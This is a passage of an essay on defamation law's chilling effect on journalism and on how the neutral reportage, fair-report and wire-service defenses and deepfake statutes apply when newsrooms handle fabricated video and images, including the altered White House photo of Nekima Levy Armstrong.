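*Defamation law's chilling effect* (Dent and Kenyon, 2004) compared more than 1,400 articles from Australian and American newspapers. Australian defamation law was much more favorable to claimants than American law. The American articles contained apparently defamatory allegations at nearly three times the Australian rate, and Australian papers seemed especially wary of making allegations about companies.

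That result fits a chilling effect, but it does not show that the missing Australian allegations were true. In these countries, most criticism of an identifiable person counts as defamatory in law, even when it is well founded. The American papers may have printed three times as many defamatory allegations because they exposed more wrongdoing, made more mistakes, or both.

The two countries also differ in more than their libel law, and those other differences can matter. *Investigating Chilling Effects* (Kenyon, 2010), a later study by one of the same researchers, applied the method to more than 2,600 items published in Australia, Malaysia and Singapore during two weeks of March 2007. In Malaysia's newspapers, 17% of items contained defamatory allegations, compared with 27% in Malaysiakini, an independent Malaysian news website. The Australian figure was 29%. The Malaysian newspapers and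 the website faced the same defamation law, but the newspapers belonged to companies linked to the ruling parties and needed government licences to print. Kenyon concluded that the strength of civil society and political opposition appeared to matter more than the internet itself. His figures depend on a single researcher's judgment of what was defamatory, though he was interested mainly in how the countries compared.

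British evidence comes mostly from interviews. In *Libel and the Media* (1997), Eric Barendt, Laurence Lustgarten, Kenneth Norrie and Hugh Stephenson studied how journalists, editors and their lawyers worked before the House of Lords decided Albert Reynolds's case. They found a direct chill, in which lawyers had passages removed before publication, and a structural chill, in which journalists had absorbed the law's restrictions so thoroughly that they avoided some subjects. The structural chill leaves little trace, because a story that nobody pursues never reaches a lawyer.

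Kenyon, Partlett and Walker (2004), in *Defamation Law and Free Speech*, compared interviews with the British media from before and after the *Reynolds* ruling. Newsrooms there had changed, but less dramatically than the American press had after *Sullivan*. The model would predict this smaller change if editors were unsure how much credit judges would give them for checking.

*Online chilling effects in England and Wales* (2015) reports two 2013 surveys of online journalists, which found that most of their encounters with defamation and privacy law took place outside court, especially at very local sites. Many of the journalists had no in-house lawyer, and those without one are the most likely to take down a true story after one threatening letter, much as platforms delete lawful posts after a complaint.

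The most recent British study, the University of Sheffield's *Self-censorship on the rise*, draws on 2023 interviews with 31 journalists and editors, four media lawyers and 14 experts from regulators and campaign groups. It reports that defamation and privacy were still the main legal worries, and that habitual caution was changing what outlets published. Interviews like these can show how fear of liability discourages reporting, but not how many true stories it stops or whether it also prevents false ones. Journalists also have an interest in telling researchers that the law is too strict.

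### What nobody has measured for fabricated media

No published study appears to have tested how the fault standard affects newsrooms that receive clips they suspect are AI-made. The studies above mostly concern written allegations, where an editor's main worry is whether a source is telling the truth. With a clip, the editor also has to decide whether the event shown took place, and forensic checks may leave her no surer.

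Most of the numbers in the model are also unknown. Nobody has published a good estimate of what share of the unsolicited clips newsrooms receive are fabricated, or of what it costs to authenticate one. Courts have decided too few cases against people who aired fabricated clips for anyone to estimate the chance of liability, with or without a check. The model can show which of these numbers matter, but not whether the typical American station is closer to the $2,000 case or the $6,000 one.

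American newsrooms are an unusually good place to test this, because the same editor already works under the actual malice standard when a clip shows an official and usually under negligence when it shows a private person. Researchers could give editors the ballot video in two versions, one naming the director and one naming a poll worker, and let them drop it, publish it or pay for checks out of a fixed budget. If half the clips were genuine, they could count both the fakes that each standard kept out and the true stories that it suppressed. They would have to account for a corrupt director being bigger news than a corrupt poll worker, and for the chance that editors who know they are in an experiment might check more than usual.

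South Korea's new law might also allow researchers to compare outlets before and after July 2026. They would need logs from verification desks showing every clip that came in, which checks staff made and what happened to the clip, because clips that editors drop leave no public record.

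## When a fake is itself the news

An editor may know that a clip is fabricated and still have a good reason to show it. When Senator Lee posted the forged Powell letter, the news was that a senator had fallen for it, and a journalist's copy of his deleted post proved that he had. Editors may also have to report on a clip before anyone knows whether it is real, because an official is already using it to demand an arrest or a resignation. In both situations the outlet wants to report a claim without vouching for it, which the republication rule makes risky. American courts have developed three defenses for people who repeat others' claims, but none was designed for video.

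### An accusation that is news because someone made it

In April 1972 Robert Arbib, who edited a National Audubon Society journal, attacked scientists who cited its bird counts as proof that birds were thriving despite the pesticide DDT. He wrote that any "scientist" who said so was either "being paid to lie" or parroting something he knew little about. John Devlin, a New York Times reporter, pressed Arbib for names and got five, including a Nobel laureate's. Devlin tried to call all five, reached three, and printed their angry replies alongside the accusation. Three of the scientists sued, and a jury awarded them $61,000 in total.

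The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit reversed the verdict in *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977). Judge Irving Kaufman wrote that when a responsible, prominent organisation makes serious charges against a public figure, the First Amendment protects accurate and disinterested reporting of them, "regardless of the reporter's private views regarding their validity". He reasoned that the news was that someone had made the accusations. A publisher loses this protection by endorsing the charges or by distorting them to launch an attack of its own.

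Lawyers call this defense neutral reportage. It protects reporters more than the actual malice standard does, because it covers a reporter who seriously doubts what she is repeating. Kaufman did not need this broader protection, because he also found no evidence that Devlin had doubts.

Sosner and Freeman (2018), in *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine*, make the best argument for the defense. They imagine a senator who tells a reporter that a colleague takes bribes. The reporter doesn't believe the accusation, but she reports it because a senator made it, and she adds that there is no evidence for it. Under the ordinary rules, her caveat helps the colleague prove actual malice. Rolling Stone's editor's note caused the magazine similar trouble. Under neutral reportage, the caveat would not count against her, and a judge could end the case without examining what she believed.

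Courts are divided over the neutral reportage defense. Sosner and Freeman cite a 2006 count in which 17 jurisdictions accepted some version and 13 rejected it. New York's state courts reject it, even though the federal appeals court that created it sits there. Critics object that the Supreme Court bases protection on who is suing, not on how newsworthy the story is, and that the defense lets a newspaper spread an accusation it knows to be false.

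The second objection is serious for fabricated media. Suppose a mayor posts the fabricated video of the senator promising her vote for $50,000, and a television station's verification desk finds that it is fake. Read literally, *Edwards* would let the station play the clip and add the senator's denial without disclosing its own finding. Viewers would then weigh what looks like proof against a bare denial. In *Barry v. Time* (1984), a federal judge in California accepted that a report can be neutral and still give readers reasons to distrust the accuser. For fabricated media, a court should go further and allow the defense only if the outlet tells its audience what it knows.

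The station can report that the mayor has accused the senator of taking a bribe without playing the video. If it plays the video, it also gives viewers apparent evidence that the accusation is true, and no court seems to have decided whether neutral reportage covers that. *Edwards* also requires a "responsible" source. A mayor who has posted fakes before may no longer qualify, although his record arguably makes his latest fake bigger news.

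After the 2020 election, guests and hosts on Fox News claimed that Dominion, a maker of voting machines, had rigged the count. When Dominion sued for defamation, Fox argued that it had neutrally reported newsworthy allegations. Without such a defense, it said, CNN could be liable for reporting Governor Andrew Cuomo's claim that the women accusing him of sexual misconduct were lying, if some CNN editors believed the women. In March 2023 Judge Eric Davis of the Delaware Superior Court, applying New York law, rejected the defense. According to First Amendment Watch, he added that the evidence would not have supported it even if New York recognised it. Fox's example is a fair criticism of the ordinary rules, but the defense would not have helped a network whose own hosts sided with Dominion's accusers. Fox settled for $787.5 million before trial.

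### When the accusation is about a private person

In 1968 Khalid Khawar, a young photojournalist covering a rally for a Pakistani periodical, stood near Robert Kennedy moments before Kennedy was assassinated. Twenty years later a book claimed that the real killer was a man called Ali Ahmand, and included a photograph that showed Khawar. The Globe, a supermarket tabloid, reported the theory in 1989. It enlarged the photograph and added an arrow identifying Khawar, by then a farmer in California, as the assassin.

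The Los Angeles Times' *Tabloid That Repeated False Charge Held Liable* reports that the Globe said it had only reported what the book claimed, and that many mainstream news organisations supported the tabloid. In *Khawar v. Globe International* (1998), the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld a $1.2 million verdict. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *'Neutral report' privilege does not apply to private figures* (1998) explains that the court refused to extend the neutral report privilege to reports about private figures and left open whether it exists for reports about public figures. The judges thought the Globe could easily have taken the time to investigate a 20-year-old murder before repeating the charge.

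Few readers could have connected the name Ali Ahmand with a farmer called Khawar, but anyone who knew him could recognise the face the arrow pointed to. A fabricated video identifies its victim in the same way, even if the accuser never names her. If the mayor's video showed a temporary poll worker shredding ballots, a station in California could not rely on neutral reportage. It could still report that the mayor had posted a video accusing an election worker, without showing the clip or naming her.

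### Official proceedings and news agencies

The fair-report privilege is older than neutral reportage, and courts accept it much more widely. Under the Restatement, it protects reports of official actions or proceedings, and of public meetings on matters of public concern, if the reports are accurate and complete or are fair summaries. It applies even if the reporter knows a speaker at the meeting is lying. The privilege often ends cases early. In March 2026, for instance, the Media Law Resource Center reported that a federal court in Tennessee had relied partly on it to dismiss a January 6 participant's suit against a television company.

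The privilege depends on where the speaker makes the claim. In the Pennsylvania case *Norton v. Glenn* (2004), a borough councillor named Glenn made lurid accusations about two colleagues in the council chamber and repeated them outside, and a local newspaper reported both. The newspaper could claim the privilege for the remarks in the chamber, but the state's highest court refused to recognise neutral reportage for those made outside. The newspaper had thought voters should know how Glenn behaved, and voters removed him at the next election.

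If a mayor plays the fabricated video at a council meeting, it becomes part of an official proceeding, and a station can report that he played it. A post on his personal account is more like a remark made outside the meeting. Posts on a government account fall between the two, and states differ on whether the fair report privilege covers informal official statements. Under the Restatement, the privilege covers reports of an arrest and the charge, but not reports of what the police say about the facts of the case.

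An outlet that adopts the accusation also loses the privilege. Bloomberg Law reported that Judge Davis ruled in April 2025 that the privilege did not protect Newsmax, another channel that had broadcast the claims about Dominion. According to the Delaware Superior Court's opinion, Dominion's evidence included an email in which a Newsmax manager wrote that giving guests a microphone when nobody on air was equipped to question them "may be fun, but it's terrible journalism". Newsmax later settled for $67 million.

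English law gives more protection to reports of official posts. A 1996 statute protects fair and accurate reports of public meetings and copies of material that any country's government issues to inform the public. The outlet must publish a reasonable reply if the injured person asks for one. 5RB's *Significant judgment on reporting privilege* describes a December 2024 decision in which the Court of Appeal ruled for Geo, a Pakistani broadcaster that had carried a politician's rally speech live. The duty to publish a reply suits fabricated media because the person depicted often has the best evidence that a clip is false.

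The wire-service defense lets an outlet reprint a reputable agency's story without repeating the agency's checks, but only if the outlet makes no substantial changes. It doesn't cover a clip taken directly from the mayor, since he isn't a news agency, but if an agency distributes his clip as genuine, the defense applies until the agency withdraws it. In March 2024 Kensington Palace released a family photograph of the Princess of Wales. The Columbia Journalism Review's *How Should Journalists Call Out Lies in the Age of Trump* recounts that four major agencies retracted it within hours because of signs of manipulation. The picture defamed nobody, but if it had, the defense would have covered a newspaper that ran it before the retraction, but not one that ran it after receiving the notice.

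| Defense | Does it cover the mayor's fabricated video of the senator? | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral reportage | In some states it covers a report of his accusation; whether it covers playing the clip is unsettled | Endorsing the accusation, or a private victim |
| Fair report | Yes, if he plays the clip at a council meeting; probably not if he posts it on a personal account | An unfair or inaccurate report |
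| Wire service | Only for an outlet that got the clip from a reputable agency | A retraction, or obvious signs of fabrication |

### News exemptions in deepfake statutes

Laws that restrict deepfakes usually exempt news coverage, but the conditions vary. California's first election deepfake law, passed in 2019, exempted broadcasters that showed a deepfake "as part of a bona fide newscast, news interview, news documentary" or live coverage of news events. The broadcaster had to clearly acknowledge "that there are questions about the authenticity" of the item. The law also exempted websites and periodicals if they stated that the item "does not accurately represent the speech or conduct of the candidate".

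The second condition is harder to meet on the first day of a story. When outlets don't yet know whether a clip is real, a television station can truthfully say that there are questions about it, but a newspaper's website cannot truthfully say that it is false. The website would probably have escaped liability anyway, because the law applied only to people who acted with actual malice and meant to injure the candidate or deceive voters. Still, a legislature that wants outlets to report honestly on unresolved clips should accept a statement of doubt from all of them.

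Hawaii's exemption for broadcasters was too generous because it had no such condition. It protected the outlets best able to check a clip and left Dawn O'Brien at risk of prosecution.

Whether bloggers and commentators qualify depends on the wording. California's exemption covered any website that "routinely carries news and commentary of general interest", which should include many political blogs. It would be harder to apply to a blog about a single trial, or to someone who posts about politics twice a year. Britain's exemption from its false communications offence is much narrower. A recognised news publisher must, among other conditions, publish news produced by more than one person under editorial control, follow a standards code and have a complaints procedure, so a blogger who works alone cannot qualify. In Florida a jury and a judge disagreed over whether Milagro Gramz was a media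 defendant, and such disputes are likely wherever an exemption depends on a person's occupation.

Constitutional law gives legislatures little reason to favour news organisations. In *Obsidian Finance v. Cox* (2014), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a blogger has the same First Amendment protection against defamation claims as the institutional press. An exemption would be better if it covered anyone who shows a fake to report on it and makes that clear to viewers. It would then protect a careful blogger but not a television station that aired the fake as real.

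### Whether debunking spreads the fake

An exemption for coverage makes sense only if the coverage does more good than harm. *Countering the Mosaic of Threats to Press Functions* (2025) argues that reporters under commercial pressure have amplified unreliable online material, and that established outlets have given conspiracy theories a wider audience. The fabricated video of a Conservative MP's defection is a good example, because few people had seen it online before the press discussed it. A 2020 review by Yariv Tsfati and colleagues found that few people visit fake news websites, but many have heard of the best-known fake stories. It suggested that most of them did so through mainstream coverage.

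Hearing a false claim can make people more likely to believe it. In experiments by Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand (2018), people who had seen a false headline once rated it as slightly more accurate when they saw it again, even if it had been tagged as disputed by fact-checkers. An explanation seems to work better than a tag. In three experiments with 1,718 participants, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick (2020) corrected false claims that participants had probably never heard. A week later, people who had received the corrections generally believed the claims no more than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections.

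This is reassuring about careful debunking, but the corrections concerned written claims, and participants read the corrections. Many people who scroll past a news story see only the picture. Other research has found that deepfake videos can influence even viewers who have seen a warning. The evidence therefore supports editors usually leaving a fake alone if hardly anyone has seen it, unless the person who posted it is important enough to be the story. It also supports marking the picture itself as fake if they do cover it, because people may share it without the article.

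The Associated Press's rule against using doubtful pictures exempts an AI-generated illustration or artwork that is the subject of a story, if the caption clearly identifies it. But captions are easy to crop out. First Draft, a nonprofit that trained journalists to handle misinformation until 2022, recommended marking the image itself, and fact-checkers now commonly stamp a word such as "FAKE" across a screenshot. A marked still is usually safer than the video because it shows readers which clip the story is about without replaying the invented scene. Video is worth showing when the evidence of fabrication is in the movement or sound, and the label should then stay on screen throughout.

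### The altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis NAACP, over a protest that disrupted a church service in St. Paul. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. Later that day the White House posted the same photograph altered to show her weeping, with a caption calling her a "far-left agitator". Her husband filmed the arrest for more than seven minutes, and she did not appear to cry at any point, according to *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026). In his video, an agent filming her promised that the footage would not go on Twitter.

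The White House did not disclose that it had altered the protester's photo, the Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) reported. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* found the picture highly realistic, with the alteration apparent only beside the earlier version. A Google watermarking system initially flagged the image, according to The Intercept (2026). Kaelan Dorr, a White House communications official, answered critics by calling the image a meme and writing that "the memes will continue."

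Here the maker was known, but Levy Armstrong could hardly sue the White House, because federal law preserves the government's immunity from libel claims. A newsroom that reprinted the picture would probably be safe too. She called it "so degrading" in IBTimes UK's *ICE Protester Defamed by White House with AI-Generated Photo*, but being shown in tears is not disgraceful, so the image is probably not defamatory. Some states also allow suits for portraying a person in a false and highly offensive way, but Minnesota does not. The defenses would matter if the White House had instead altered the photograph to show her kicking an agent. She would probably count as a public figure in this controversy and have to prove actual malice.

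A newsroom that runs the picture unlabelled within the hour, believing it is real, should win, because failing to look at Noem's account is only carelessness. But an unknown protester who had to prove only negligence would have a good case, because the original was already public and took a minute to find. The newsroom could not safely rely on the fair-report privilege. The arrest and the charge are official acts, but a picture that illustrates them is closer to a police account of the facts. An editor who has read Dorr's reply has an obvious reason to doubt the picture, and if she has also seen the original, she knows the picture is false.

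A newsroom that prints "Altered by the White House" across the picture tells readers that the White House published a fake, which is true. It needs no privilege, because courts judge defamation by the gist of the whole story. A label such as "unverified" is much weaker, because it leaves open the possibility that she kicked the agent and shows that the editor had doubts. The law therefore gives far more protection to an outlet that has established the fabrication than to one that honestly admits it doesn't know.

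**A newsroom runs it with the original.** Printing the original adds little legal protection to a clear label, but it serves readers better. Fstoppers' *Photojournalism Can't Fight AI Disinformation Alone* put the two pictures side by side. The article also reports that after a retired general shared the altered image of Alex Pretti, many social media users dismissed a genuine video of Pretti kicking a car's tail light as AI-generated. An editor who prints the original and explains where it came from gives readers a reason to trust at least one of the pictures. Every copy of the altered picture repeats the insult, so printing the original larger than the fake partly answers Levy Armstrong's complaint.

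The newsroom had the third option only because Noem had posted the original first. Otherwise it would have had nothing to compare the White House's picture with until the family released its video the next day. It could still have reported in words that the White House had posted a photograph of the arrest, while holding the picture until someone who was there could say whether it was accurate.
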